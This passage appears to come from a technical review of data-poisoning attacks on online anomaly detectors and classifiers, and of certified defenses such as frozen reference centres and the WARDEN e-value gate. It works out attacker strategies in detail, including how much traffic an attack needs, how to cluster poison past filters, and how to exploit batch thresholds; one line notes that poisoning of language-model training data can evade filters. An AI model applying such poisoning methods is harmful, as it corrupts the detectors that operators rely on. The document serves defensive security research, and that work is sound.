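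The share of traffic an attacker needs depends on how far the exploit lies outside the boundary, because the centre must move that far. The easiest of the 20 exploits tested, an overflow in a program called WebAdmin, lay 0.058 radii outside and required a calculated 5.5% of the traffic. Four more needed between 6% and 10%, and the other fifteen between 13.2% and 15.2%. In a simulation of the hardest exploit, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, which agrees well with the calculated 15.2%.

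What these percentages mean in practice depends on the site's traffic. At a site with 10,000 normal requests a day, the attacker would have to keep sending about 580 requests a day for the easiest exploit and 1,790 for the hardest (own arithmetic). Sustaining the required share might be difficult at a busy site, as Kloft and Laskov argue, but it would not be at a small one. They do not consider a limit on the attacker's share sufficient protection by itself.

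### Judging admission against the original centre

In all these versions, the centre that the attacker moves also determines which points can move it next. Suppose instead that the detector has two centres. The working centre moves and determines which points the detector flags, as before. The original centre stays frozen, and the detector learns only from points within one radius of it. The following comparison is this report's own analysis and uses Kloft and Laskov's model of arrivals.

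The attacker's best point is now at the edge of the fixed region, one radius from the original centre. If the working centre has already moved D radii, this point lies only 1 − D ahead of it. The expected change per arrival is

[ν(1 − D) − (1 − ν)D] / n = (ν − D) / n,

so the expected displacement tends to ν instead of ν/(1 − ν).

| Attacker's share ν | Moving reference, ν/(1 − ν) | Frozen reference, ν |
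|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |

The difference comes from the feedback described in the previous section. With a moving reference, the attacker can place a point at D + 1, so the average position of the next admitted point is ν + νD. This line has intercept ν and slope ν, so its equilibrium, given by a/(1 − b), is ν/(1 − ν). Freezing the reference reduces the slope to zero, which lowers the equilibrium to ν.

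When an attacker supplies a small share of the data, the intercept accounts for nearly all the damage, so freezing the centre achieves very little. Among the 20 web exploits, freezing would have raised the share an attacker needed from 5.5% to 5.8% for the easiest and from 15.2% to 17.9% for the hardest. An operator gains almost nothing from a frozen centre if they can be sure that no attacker will supply a tenth of the data in any period as long as the window.

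But operators can seldom be sure of that, and the frozen version has a limit that does not depend on ν. Its working centre is an average of points inside the fixed region, so it cannot leave that region. D therefore stays at or below 1 for any number of attack points, in any order. The burst of 2,000 points that moved the ordinary centre two radii would move the frozen version's centre by 0.86. Even an attacker who sends all the traffic cannot reach a target more than two radii from the original centre, whereas with a moving reference an attacker can reach some of those targets with slightly more than half the traffic. The frozen version also does not need the artificial assumption about normal points, because those within one radius of the original centre always remain admissible. With a moving reference and a large ν, the displacements in the table are probably too low, since the detector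 would start to reject the normal points that limit the centre's movement.

The drawback is that the detector also rejects legitimate drift beyond the fixed radius. If a redesign of the website shifted normal traffic by two radii, the detector would learn from none of the new requests, however many arrived. A detector with a moving reference could follow the same change if it happened gradually, but it would also follow an attacker, because it cannot tell the two apart. Balachandran describes the frozen-reserve gate as a conformal completion of Kloft and Laskov's programme, with ranks in place of the radius.

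### Filters fitted to clean and to poisoned data

A similar contrast appears when a defender removes outliers from labelled data before training a classifier. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) combined two filters. One removes examples too far from the centre of their own class. The other projects each example onto the line between the two class centres and removes those too far along it, which leaves a slab of permitted positions. The defender then trains a support vector machine on the remaining examples to separate the classes with a flat boundary.

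Steinhardt and colleagues compared two filters that obtain the class centres differently. The fixed filter uses the true centres, which the attacker cannot influence. They call it an oracle because no real defender knows these centres exactly, though a trusted data set would provide an estimate. The other filter calculates the centres from all the training data, including the poison. The table shows the results for two image sets, handwritten ones and sevens (MNIST-1-7) and photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), when the attacker adds 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

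| Test error | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed filter, worst attack tried | at most 4% | at most 4% |
| Fixed filter, certified bound | 7% | 10% |
| Filter fitted to poisoned data, attack found | 40% | 22% |

In this example ν is about 0.23, since 30 of every 130 examples are poisoned. Under the centroid model, the two filters would differ only modestly, 0.23 radii against 0.30 (own arithmetic). The difference here is much greater because the attacker can rotate the slab as well as shift a boundary. Placing nearly all the poison on one spot moves a class centre and so rotates the line between the centres. The slab turns with that line and now includes the spot, which the original slab would have excluded.

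With a fixed filter, one can also prove more. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples per clean one. For any candidate classifier, Steinhardt and colleagues calculate

average loss on the clean data + ε × the largest loss on any example the filter permits.

The loss is at least 1 for each mistake, so an upper bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate. Every candidate classifier gives a valid upper limit on the damage an attacker can do, and the algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues searches for the lowest limit. As it searches, it collects the most damaging examples it finds, and these form an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit must be close to the true worst case. If the filter depends on the poison, the permitted region changes with the attack, and the limit and the attack's damage are no longer guaranteed to converge. For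 small amounts of poison, up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets with the filter fitted to poisoned data.

The certificates are approximate. They assume that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the training data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter to the classifier. The loss must also be convex, which excludes neural networks. Calculating the bound also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues intend it for assessing a defence at the design stage.

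### Attacks that pass a fixed filter

A fixed filter does not help much if it permits harmful examples. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data, even though the filter used the true class centres. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. An attacker can vary the irrelevant features freely and stay inside the region the filter permits.

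In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed better attacks against five types of filter. Each filter was fitted to the contaminated data and set to remove 5% of each class. Again with 3% poison, the attacks raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%, and on a set of Enron e-mails sorted into spam and non-spam from 3% to 24%. The earlier attacks they tried did not get past these filters, so a defender who had tested only against those attacks would have thought the filters safe.

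One of Koh and colleagues' attacks places the poisoned examples in a tight cluster. A filter that removes examples far from their five nearest neighbours will not remove the cluster, because the poisoned examples are each other's neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering need not weaken an attack on a support vector machine if the filter is fixed and its permitted region for each class is convex. Copies of just two examples, one per class, can then achieve any result that many different examples can. Clustering would not protect the poison from a filter that measured distances only to a frozen reserve, since the poisoned examples would not count as neighbours (own analysis). Memory banks of normal examples share the nearest-neighbour filter's weakness to clustered poison.

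Filters based on class centres are harder to fool with a cluster. Koh and colleagues searched for the most harmful examples that such a filter would permit, and measured how much the attacker gains by also steering the filter. They compared an attacker who planned against a filter fitted to clean data with one who kept updating the plan as the poison changed the filter. In both cases, the defender fitted the filter to the contaminated data. With 3% poison, steering added only a few percentage points to the error on the Enron e-mails. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, it raised the increase in error from 1.1 to 7.5 points. As in the centroid model, a moving reference makes little difference until the attacker supplies a large share of the data.

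It also follows that a frozen filter would not have protected the Enron classifier. An attack planned entirely against filters fitted to clean data still reached an error of 22.5%, and most of its poisoned examples should pass a frozen copy of those filters. The certificate for MNIST-1-7 held up better. The one new attack that Koh and colleagues tried on that dataset at 3% poison had no appreciable effect. Its classes are well separated, so an example that passes the filter can do little harm. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters for language-model training data, including some tuned to the exact attack, and reports that poisoning can still work despite them.

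### Certificates against an attacker who reacts

Steinhardt and colleagues consider an attacker who poisons a data set once, before training. In a stream, the attacker can watch the model change and choose each point accordingly. Two later papers prove limits on this kind of attacker when the set of permitted points is fixed.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) gives a condition under which an attacker cannot reach a particular target model. If a convex region drawn around everything the filter permits contains no example pointing straight from the initial model towards the target, no number of poisoned examples will produce the target. The limit of one radius on how far the frozen detector's centre can move also holds regardless of how much data the attacker sends.

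*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general method. Each point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who sees the entire history and may choose any point in a fixed set. The paper describes earlier certificates as limited to attackers who do not react, although Kloft and Laskov's bound already covered, for one detector, an attacker who reacts to the current centre.

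The method uses an auxiliary function λ of the model's parameters. Once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour, λ has no upward or downward trend, so its average change per step is zero. The attacker's average gain therefore cannot exceed the largest possible value of

current gain + expected change in λ,

taken over all parameters and all permitted attack points. Any choice of λ gives a valid bound, and a good choice gives a tight one.

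The frozen-centre detector is a simple example (own analysis). Let the attacker's gain be the displacement D, and choose λ = nD. The expected change in λ is at most ν − D, so D plus this change is at most ν wherever the centre is. No strategy can therefore achieve a long-run average displacement above ν, however it responds to the detector.

Bose and colleagues analyse a similar example. They estimate the mean of a stream with a running average, confine the attacker to a ball around the true mean, and bound the average squared error. They do the same for linear classifiers and test the bounds on image data with 1% to 5% poison. Every attack they tried did less damage than the certified bound. They also use the certificates to choose how strongly to regularise the classifier by penalising large weights.

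Bose and colleagues assume that the system limits the attacker to a fixed set of points. They justify this by noting that inputs may have a limited range or that the attacker may need to avoid an outlier detector. If that detector learns from the same stream, the permitted set changes and the certificate no longer applies. Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work.

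## A certified gate: admitting data by comparison with a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy for the self-poisoning dictionary of outliers is a gate called WARDEN. It works like the frozen centre, but ranks each candidate among reserve examples instead of measuring its distance from a point. The dictionary can influence what the detector flags but not what the gate admits, so the upper limit on wrong admissions stays the same however impure the dictionary becomes. However, the gate misses isolated outliers, and the dictionary added nothing to detection.

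### From a batch to the dictionary

Before deployment, the operator fixes a scoring function, which measures how far an example lies from its nearest neighbours in a fixed set of normal examples. The operator also records the scores of the m examples in the reserve. For each batch of K new examples, the gate takes five steps.

1. It scores every example with the frozen function.
2. It ranks each score among the reserve scores, which gives a conformal p-value.
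3. It converts each p-value to an e-value with the formula e = c·p^(c−1).
4. It applies a selection rule called e-BH to the K e-values, at a level δ chosen by the operator.
5. It adds the examples that pass to the dictionary. If none pass, the dictionary stays as it was.

Since only normal examples are wrong entries in a dictionary of outliers, an attacker's item that enters counts as a correct admission.

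The third step is valid because c·p^(c−1) averages 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1. Vovk and Wang prove the general rule, which the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) restates: a decreasing function turns every valid p-value into a valid e-value if and only if its integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. The value of c must be fixed in advance, because picking the most favourable c for each p-value would give larger numbers that are no longer e-values.

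### The e-BH rule on five points

The selection rule comes from Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. They adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), a standard method for picking discoveries out of many simultaneous tests, so that it takes e-values instead of p-values. Sort the K e-values from largest to smallest and write e₍ₖ₎ for the one in place k. Find the largest k for which

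e₍ₖ₎ ≥ K / (δk),

and admit the k examples with the largest e-values. If no k qualifies, admit nothing.

Take five candidates and δ = 0.1, so that the bar at place k is 50/k (the reference's own example).

| Place k | e-value | Bar 50/k | Clears it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | no |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | yes |
| 3 | 18 | 16.7 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 12.5 | no |
| 5 | 0.4 | 10 | no |

The third example is the last to clear its bar, so the gate admits the first three. This includes the first, even though its e-value of 40 is below its bar of 50. The bar falls as more candidates pass together, so strong candidates help one another get admitted. If the third e-value were 16 instead of 18, the gate would admit two examples. If the second were also 20 instead of 30, it would admit none, even though the largest would still be 40.

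Wang and Ramdas prove that the expected share of wrong admissions in a batch is at most δ, counting the share as zero when the gate admits nothing. If the gate admits n examples, each has an e-value e of at least K/(δn), so 1/n ≤ δe/K. Each wrong admission adds 1/n to the wrong share, so that share is at most δ/K times the sum of the e-values of all the normal examples in the batch. There are at most K normal examples, and each one's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most δ.

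The last step adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another. The ordinary BH procedure needs stronger assumptions. Bates and colleagues prove that it controls the false discovery rate on average for conformal p-values when the new examples are independent of one another and of the reserve. An attacker who has read the reserve can choose items that depend on it, and then their proof no longer applies. The e-BH proof still applies because it doesn't use the attacker's e-values.

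### A ceiling that ignores the bank

Balachandran derives a second bound, on the number of wrong admissions rather than their share.

A batch of K examples can yield at most K admissions, so the bar K/(δn) never falls below 1/δ. Every admitted example therefore has e ≥ 1/δ, whatever else the batch contains. Since e falls as p rises, this is the same as a ceiling on the p-value:

p ≤ κ, where κ = (cδ)^(1/(1−c)).

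For a fixed reserve, a new normal example has some chance v of scoring high enough to meet this condition. That chance depends on the reserve, the scoring function and the normal population, but not on the dictionary, which isn't used to compute p. If a batch contains at most K normal examples, the expected number of wrong admissions is at most Kv.

The operator does not know v but can bound it, because a reserve that makes v large is an unlikely draw. Balachandran's operating point is K = 64, m = 1,500, δ = 0.1 and c = 0.1. This gives κ = 0.01^(1/0.9), or about 0.006, so an admitted normal example must outscore the ninth-highest reserve score. By definition, only eight reserve scores lie above the ninth. If as many as 1% of normal examples scored that high, one would expect 15 of the 1,500 to do so, and a reserve with eight or fewer would turn up only about 4% of the time (own arithmetic).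 The largest v for which such a reserve still has a 5% chance is about 0.0096. Hence, for at least 95% of reserves,

expected wrong admissions per batch ≤ W = 64 × 0.0096 ≈ 0.62.

Averaged over all reserves, the bound is about 0.38 (my calculation). If the reserve is among the unlucky 5%, the true rate may exceed 0.62 in every batch.

The e-BH guarantee on the wrong share also holds on average over reserves. With a particular reserve, the e-values of normal examples could average more than 1, and Wang and Ramdas show that the guarantee then weakens in proportion, so an average of 1.2 turns a limit of 0.10 into 0.12. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/1,501, which removes the largest e-values. At this operating point, a normal example's e-value averages only about 0.55, and this average varies across reserves with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (own arithmetic), so it stays below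 1 for nearly every reserve.

### Nine at a time

With 1,500 reserve scores, K = 64 and δ = 0.1, the same cap on the e-values means that the gate admits either no examples or at least nine at once, which the preprint does not discuss (own analysis). An example that outscores the entire reserve has p = 1/1,501 and an e-value of about 72.2. The e-value required at place k is 640/k, which is 80 at the eighth place and 71.1 at the ninth. A group of nine passes only if every member outscores the entire reserve. Larger groups can be slightly less extreme. For example, seventeen examples pass together even if one reserve score is higher than each of theirs. A single payment, however bizarre, would not enter the dictionary on its own. For the gate to admit a lone outlier with the same K and δ, the reserve would have to hold about 17,000 examples.

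This explains why the gate makes so few mistakes. A batch of 64 normal examples practically never contains a group extreme enough to pass, so wrong admissions happen almost only when many real outliers have already made admission easier. WARDEN stores almost nothing from batches with no outliers, where the quota detectors still had to store seven examples.

Wang and Ramdas remark that e-BH will typically not be more powerful than BH when the only available e-values are converted p-values. They also describe the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction (BY), which makes BH valid under any dependence by dividing the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, about 4.74 for a batch of 64. The table compares e-BH, BH and BY at the published settings (own arithmetic).

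| Rule | Fewest top-ranked examples it admits | Highest p-value it can ever admit | Valid under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 1 | 0.1 | no |
| BY | 3 | 0.021 | yes |
| e-BH with c = 0.1 | 9 | 0.006 | yes |

BY gives the same guarantee as e-BH on the share of wrong admissions and reacts to three extreme examples instead of nine. But its loosest cut-off is about 3.5 times as high, so the ceiling on the number of wrong admissions would rise by roughly the same factor. That is a reason to prefer e-BH if the ceiling matters most, though BY may well be the better choice if the dictionary should learn from small groups of outliers.

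### Why the share in each batch is not enough

Limiting the expected wrong share to 0.1 in every batch does not keep the wrong share of the dictionary near a tenth in the long run, as Balachandran shows with a counterexample. Suppose the stream contains only normal examples, and each one's e-value is 640 with probability 1/640 and otherwise 0. These e-values are valid because they average 1. A single e-value of 640 meets the threshold for the top-ranked example, so that example is admitted. If the examples are independent, about one batch in ten admits something, and everything admitted is normal and therefore wrong. The wrong share is 1 in those batches and 0 in the others, so it averages just under 0.1, within the limit. After 1,000 batches the dictionary holds about 100 entries, all of them wrong.

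The per-batch average includes all the batches that admitted nothing, each counted as a perfect zero. The dictionary contains no trace of those batches.

Balachandran credits the gate's frozen evidence and absolute threshold of 1/δ with closing this gap. They close only part of it (own analysis). The e-values in the counterexample don't depend on the dictionary either, and 640 is far above the threshold of 10. The two features do rule out acceleration, because the expected number of wrong entries per batch stays at or below W at every level of impurity. Whether the share of wrong entries stays low also depends on how many real outliers enter.

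The long-run theorem makes this precise. In any one batch, the number of wrong admissions can differ from its expected value by chance, but by no more than 64, and such differences average out over time. With probability one, the long-run average of wrong admissions per batch is therefore at most W. If the gate also admits at least r real outliers per batch on average, the impurity eventually satisfies

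ρ ≤ W / (W + r).

This limit does not rise with the current impurity, so for any contamination rate that keeps r above zero, the gated detector has no tipping point and feedback cannot lead to complete poisoning.

The limit's usefulness depends heavily on r. The table compares the best case, in which the gate admits every outlier in the stream, with the equilibria I calculated from Balachandran's measured coefficients for the ungated dictionary.

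| Contamination rate π | Outliers per batch | Gated, limit on ρ | Ungated, equilibrium ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

At 1% contamination, then, the theorem allows almost half the dictionary to be wrong even if the gate misses nothing. In an evenly mixed stream, the gate would miss nearly everything, because batches with nine outliers are extremely rare at 1% contamination and make up fewer than one in five at 10% (own arithmetic). With r close to zero, the limit on the share of wrong entries approaches 1 and is uninformative, although the limit on their number still holds. The gate therefore depends on bursts to admit anything, even though bursts ruined the ungated dictionary.

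The formula also counts every admission since the start, so it describes a dictionary that discards nothing. A dictionary with a maximum size holds only recent admissions, so its impurity can exceed the limit after a stretch with few real outliers.

The theorem also covers each batch only separately, so its guarantee need not hold if an operator chooses to inspect the dictionary when it looks worst. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, study a related problem, in which evidence for many hypotheses accumulates and the analyst may stop at any time. A running e-value for one hypothesis remains valid if the decision to stop depends only on that hypothesis's own data. But e-BH combines evidence from all the hypotheses, and past data from one stream can contain information about the future of another. Wang and colleagues show that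 the guarantee still holds if the streams are independent, or if each new set of observations depends on the past only through covariates that the analyst has recorded. Balachandran leaves a version of the gate with a guarantee valid at any stopping time as an open problem.

### An attacker who has read everything

Balachandran extends the results, with the same constants, to an attacker who knows the full history, the reserve and the code, and who may send anything.

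The proof follows from how the ceiling is constructed. Only normal examples can be wrong admissions, and the attacker does not write those but can change which of them get in. For example, by sending 63 items that outscore the whole reserve, an attacker lowers the bar for the one remaining place in the batch from 640 to 10 (own arithmetic). But W already counts every normal example that could pass at a bar of 10, whether or not the gate would have admitted it, so lowering the bar cannot push wrong admissions above W. Waiting for a good moment does not help either, because the ceiling applies to each batch whatever happened in earlier ones.

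The result depends on the following premises, some of which appear only in the proofs.

- The scoring function, the reserve, c and δ are all fixed before deployment, and the attacker cannot alter them.
- The reserve contains only normal examples, drawn independently from the normal population. The lemma mentions only exchangeability, but the binomial calculation behind W requires independence. Bates and colleagues likewise need independence for their high-probability bounds.
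- Each new normal example comes from that same population, even given everything that has happened so far. This fails if the population drifts, or if the attacker can decide which normal examples arrive.
- The reserve is not among the unlucky 5%.
- For the limit on the share, real outliers keep entering the dictionary at a rate of at least r, and the dictionary discards nothing.

The last premise is weaker when an attacker is present (own analysis). If all the outliers come from the attacker, the attacker also determines r. An attacker who sends nothing that the gate would admit leaves the dictionary with only the gate's rare mistakes, so its impurity can be 1. The dictionary would have very few entries, so the harm might also be small, but the whole theorem carries over unchanged only if the attacker keeps r up.

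According to the preprint, the detector's false-positive rate is also safe from this attacker. WARDEN flags an example if either of two conformal p-values is at most α/2. The first is based on the frozen score, and the second on how close the example is to the dictionary. If both p-values are valid, each causes a false alarm with probability at most α/2, so the total false-positive rate is at most α.

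The first p-value is valid because no attacker can affect it. The second is open to doubt (own analysis). An attacker who has read the reserve could send odd items that resemble rare but legitimate payments of a kind the reserve lacks. Once those items are in the dictionary, new payments of that kind lie closer to it than the reserve examples do, which biases the comparison. Balachandran's proof requires only that the scoring function be fixed before the batch arrives, so it allows a function shaped by someone who knows the reserve. The items would still have to pass the gate, which limits this attack, and an operator can avoid it entirely by not using the second p-value.

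### What the gate did in practice

Balachandran ran WARDEN on the same 96 settings as the ungated detectors, with α = δ = 0.1. The normal examples in the reserve came from held-out data of the same kind as the stream, so the experiments satisfied the exchangeability premise. An operator whose reserve is older than the stream cannot assume exchangeability. As in the ungated runs, the outliers came from other datasets, not from an attacker.

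Across 4,800 runs in the standard configuration, the gated dictionary's impurity never exceeded 0.111, while the ungated dictionary's passed 0.9 in bursty streams with few outliers. The gated maximum can be slightly above δ because δ limits the expected share of wrong entries in a batch, not the impurity of the dictionary. The maximum may reflect one wrong entry in a group of nine, the smallest group the published rule can admit (own analysis).

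Over about 400,000 gated admissions, the average wrong share was 0.002, and the correlation between a wrong admission and the dictionary's impurity at the time was 0.01. A near-zero correlation would be expected if the gate's decisions do not depend on the dictionary, but it is not strong evidence by itself because the impurity varied little, staying between 0 and 0.111. The case that the gate severs the feedback loop rests on its design, which readers can check in the five steps.

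The false-positive rate averaged 0.056 against a nominal 0.10, and the averages for the four encoder families ranged from 0.047 to 0.061. The highest rate in any single run was 0.121, which is consistent with the guarantee because it holds on average rather than for each run. The average is low mostly because the budget is split, so the frozen score may use only α/2 = 0.05, and the dictionary p-value seldom flags anything.

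Balachandran repeated the battery once, with five new random seeds and 3,840 runs. The false-positive rate averaged 0.057, with a maximum of 0.115. In the bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, impurity stayed at or below 0.091. Six of the new runs ended with an impurity above 0.111, each with a dictionary of fewer than ten entries. In a dictionary that small, a second mistake pushes the impurity above 0.2 (own arithmetic). The theorem therefore does not guarantee the maximum of 0.111 observed in the first set of runs.

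In every run, the gated detector had the same AUROC as the frozen baseline. Balachandran points out that this was guaranteed, because WARDEN ranks examples by the frozen score alone.

The informative test of the dictionary is therefore whether it helps the detector flag outliers. Balachandran compared WARDEN with two variants that admitted exactly the same examples but made their decisions without the dictionary, one using the frozen score at α/2 and the other at the full α. Compared with the α/2 variant, the dictionary's median gain in the share of outliers caught was 0.000, and the mean rose only from 0.623 to 0.626. The dictionary flagged anything in just 18% of runs. Compared with the full-α variant, WARDEN caught a median of 0.11 less, because the frozen score would have caught more outliers with the half of the false-positive budget reserved for the dictionary. The full-α variant's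 false-positive rate averaged 0.099, close to the nominal level, though it exceeded 0.10 in 44% of runs.

On these features, then, an operator would do better to keep the frozen score, give it the whole budget, and use no dictionary. The gate would be useful where a store of past outliers improves detection, or where people need the store for another purpose, such as investigating fraud, but Balachandran's experiments include neither case.

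## What the gate's guarantee leaves out

Balachandran's theorem limits how many normal examples enter a dictionary of outliers. An attacker's own items count as outliers, so the theorem does not limit how many of them enter, what they look like or which older entries they push out.

Suppose a dictionary holds 700 entries and discards the oldest to make room for new ones. An attacker who fills every batch of 64 with bizarre items can replace the whole dictionary in 11 batches (own arithmetic). This erases the records of earlier frauds, but the impurity is zero because every new entry is an outlier. Balachandran acknowledges that an attacker can weaken the dictionary's contribution to detection, and classes this as a loss of power that leaves the guarantees intact. That loss was small in the experiments because the dictionary contributed almost nothing. Losing the earlier records would be the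 main harm wherever investigators use the dictionary as a record of past fraud.

### A bank of normal examples

The proof no longer works for a bank of normal examples, where the wrong entries are the attacker's items. The gate can bound wrong admissions to a dictionary because the reserve shows how often a normal example gets an extreme score. Bounding them for a normal bank would require knowing how often an attacker's item gets an ordinary score. No reserve can show that, because the attacker chooses the items, and a good imitation of an ordinary payment always gets an ordinary score.

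A frozen reserve would still break the feedback loop, but the attacker could set the level of contamination (own analysis). Suppose a bank stores every example whose frozen score falls in the more ordinary half of the normal range. Half of the normal examples pass, and so do all the imitations. If imitations make up 5% of the stream, they make up 9.5% of the new entries. A stricter rule raises that share, to 34% if the bank stores only the most ordinary tenth. In the admission kernel, freezing the reserve sets the slope b to zero, but the attacker controls the intercept a.

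A frozen rule can still certify where the stored items lie, as the frozen centre did. It cannot certify who sent them.

### When real outliers are few

The long-run limit on the dictionary's impurity is W/(W + r), where r is the number of real outliers admitted per batch, so the limit rises as r falls. With W at 0.62, certifying an impurity of 10% requires the gate to admit 5.6 real outliers per batch, which requires a contamination rate of at least 8.7%. Certifying 5% requires 11.8 per batch and a contamination rate of at least 18% (own arithmetic).

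The preprint uses r for two different rates. In one part of the theorem, r is the rate of all admissions and the limit is W/r, while in another it is the rate of real outliers only and the limit is W/(W + r). Putting the outlier rate into W/r gives 0.97 at 1% contamination instead of 0.49.

The ceiling W is pessimistic because it applies the lowest possible bar to every normal example, and the bar falls that far only if the entire batch passes. To cause the most wrong admissions, an attacker must send enough items to lower the bar but leave room in the batch for normal examples. The attacker does best with about 30 items per batch, which causes only about 0.09 wrong admissions per batch, averaged over reserves. The 30 items also enter the dictionary, so its impurity would be about 0.3% (own arithmetic).

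An attacker who wants high impurity should send fewer items (own analysis). The gate admits no group smaller than nine, so if an attacker sends exactly eight items that outscore the whole reserve, they get in only when a normal example happens to complete the group. The table gives approximate results, averaged over reserves and assuming no other outliers.

| Attacker's items per batch | How often the gate admits a group | Wrong entries in the group |
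|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 batch in 28 | 1 of 9 |
| 7 | 1 batch in 760 | 2 of 9 |
| 6 | 1 batch in 20,000 | 3 of 9 |
| 0 | 1 batch in 5.5 trillion | 9 of 9 |

At a site with 100,000 payments a day, seven items per batch would add about two groups a day, and the dictionary's impurity would settle near 22%. Both guarantees would still hold. The average wrong share would stay far below 0.1 because the bound counts every empty batch as zero, and the number of wrong entries would stay far below W.

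This arithmetic may explain the highest impurities in Balachandran's runs. One mistake among nine entries gives the 0.111 seen in the main runs, and one among eleven gives the 0.091 seen in the repetition. The six small dictionaries that exceeded 0.111 would each have had exactly nine entries. This is only an inference, since two wrong entries in 18 also give 0.111. It could be tested against the run records, where no dictionary that started empty and used these settings should hold between one and eight entries.

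### What a larger reserve would buy

A larger reserve raises the cap on e-values, so smaller groups can enter. The table keeps the other published settings (own arithmetic).

| Reserve size m | Largest possible e-value | Smallest group admitted from a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | 10 | 64 |
| 500 | 27 | 24 |
| 1,500 | 72 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 135 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 398 | 2 |
| 17,000 | 642 | 1 |

Larger batches do not help, because the number of high-scoring examples the gate requires grows in proportion to the batch size. With 1,500 reserve examples, about 14% of any batch must outscore the whole reserve before the gate admits anything. If outliers never exceed 10% of a batch, the dictionary will stay practically empty.

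Shorter batches do help. In a batch of seven, the bar for a single example is 70, so one sufficiently odd payment can enter alone. A normal payment can also enter alone if it outscores the reserve, as about one in 1,500 does. If an evenly mixed stream has 1% contamination and every outlier outscores the reserve, about 6% of the entries would be wrong. The certified limit would still be 0.49, because W and r shrink together (own arithmetic).

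An operator could also change the formula that converts p-values to e-values. Adjusting c is not enough, since the best choice raises the largest e-value only from 72 to about 75. But the rule that Vovk and Wang proved also allows an all-or-nothing e-value, for example 750 if at most one reserve score is as high as the candidate's, and 0 otherwise. A lone outlier then clears the bar of 640. But when the stream contains no outliers, the gate admits a normal example from about one batch in 12, and eventually the dictionary contains nothing else (own analysis). This is Balachandran's counterexample from the previous section, in a form that an operator might build. With a reserve of 1,500 and batches of 64, the operator has to choose between missing lone outliers and slowly filling the dictionary with normal examples when the stream has no outliers.

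The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also reacts to single examples, but *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) argues that it is not always robust to adversarial perturbation, even though it still controls false discoveries under some dependence between normal and abnormal cases.

### One reserve for every decision

Bates and colleagues show that an unlucky set of reference examples distorts the rarest scores most. With 1,600 reference examples, a detector set to flag 10% of normal examples is very unlikely to flag more than 12%, but one set to flag 1% may well flag more than 1.5%, because few reference scores are that extreme.

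The gate operates even further out in the tail of the scores. On average, a new normal example outscores all 1,500 reserve examples with probability 1/1,501. But for one reserve in 20, the probability is at least three times as high, and it stays that high for as long as the operator keeps the reserve (own arithmetic). With such a reserve, the groups in the attack above would form more often.

The ceiling W takes this into account, since it holds for 95% of reserves. Greater certainty raises W only modestly, from 0.62 to about 0.74 if it must hold for 99% of reserves, and to about 0.90 for 99.9% (own arithmetic). The extra certainty could be worthwhile for a vendor who ships the same reserve to every customer, because an unlucky draw would then affect all of them.

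Another option is to use the corrected p-values that Bates and colleagues designed to remain valid for a chosen share of reserves. With 1,500 examples and a 90% guarantee, one of their corrections raises the smallest p-value from 0.0007 to 0.0031. The largest e-value then falls from 72 to 18, and the smallest group that can enter grows from nine to 35 (own arithmetic). The gate would become much stricter for little added protection, because the average e-value of a normal example is already well below 1 for nearly every reserve.

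### A scorer that has seen the reserve

The false-positive guarantee has a more serious gap for WARDEN's second test, which ranks an example's closeness to the dictionary against that of the reserve examples. Balachandran's proof requires only that the function scoring closeness be fixed before the batch arrives.

That condition is not enough (own analysis). A function that gives 0 to every example in the reserve and 1 to everything else can be chosen before the batch arrives, but it scores every new normal example above the whole reserve, so the detector flags them all. The proof assumes that new normal examples and reserve examples are interchangeable, but a function chosen using the reserve can score them differently.

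Other work on conformal methods states the missing condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues require a score function that treats reference and test examples symmetrically, and full conformal prediction achieves this by training on both together. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) describes an adaptive method whose score uses the pooled examples without distinguishing which came from the reference set. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) covers choosing between several predictors, and its theorem requires the selection rule to be independent of the reference data, given the new example. WARDEN's dictionary does not meet these conditions, because the gate chose the entries by comparing them with the reserve, and an attacker may have designed them after reading the reserve.

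An artificial example shows how this could raise the false-positive rate. Suppose normal payments come in 10,000 equally common and clearly distinct kinds. A reserve of 1,500 examples misses most of them. For each of 1,000 missing kinds, the attacker sends an item that resembles it but is odd enough to pass the gate. New payments of those kinds are then closer to the dictionary than any reserve example is, so the second test flags them all. They make up 10% of normal traffic, twice the 5% that the second test is allowed to flag. Real payments are less neatly separated, so an actual attack might achieve much less, but the proof does not rule it out.

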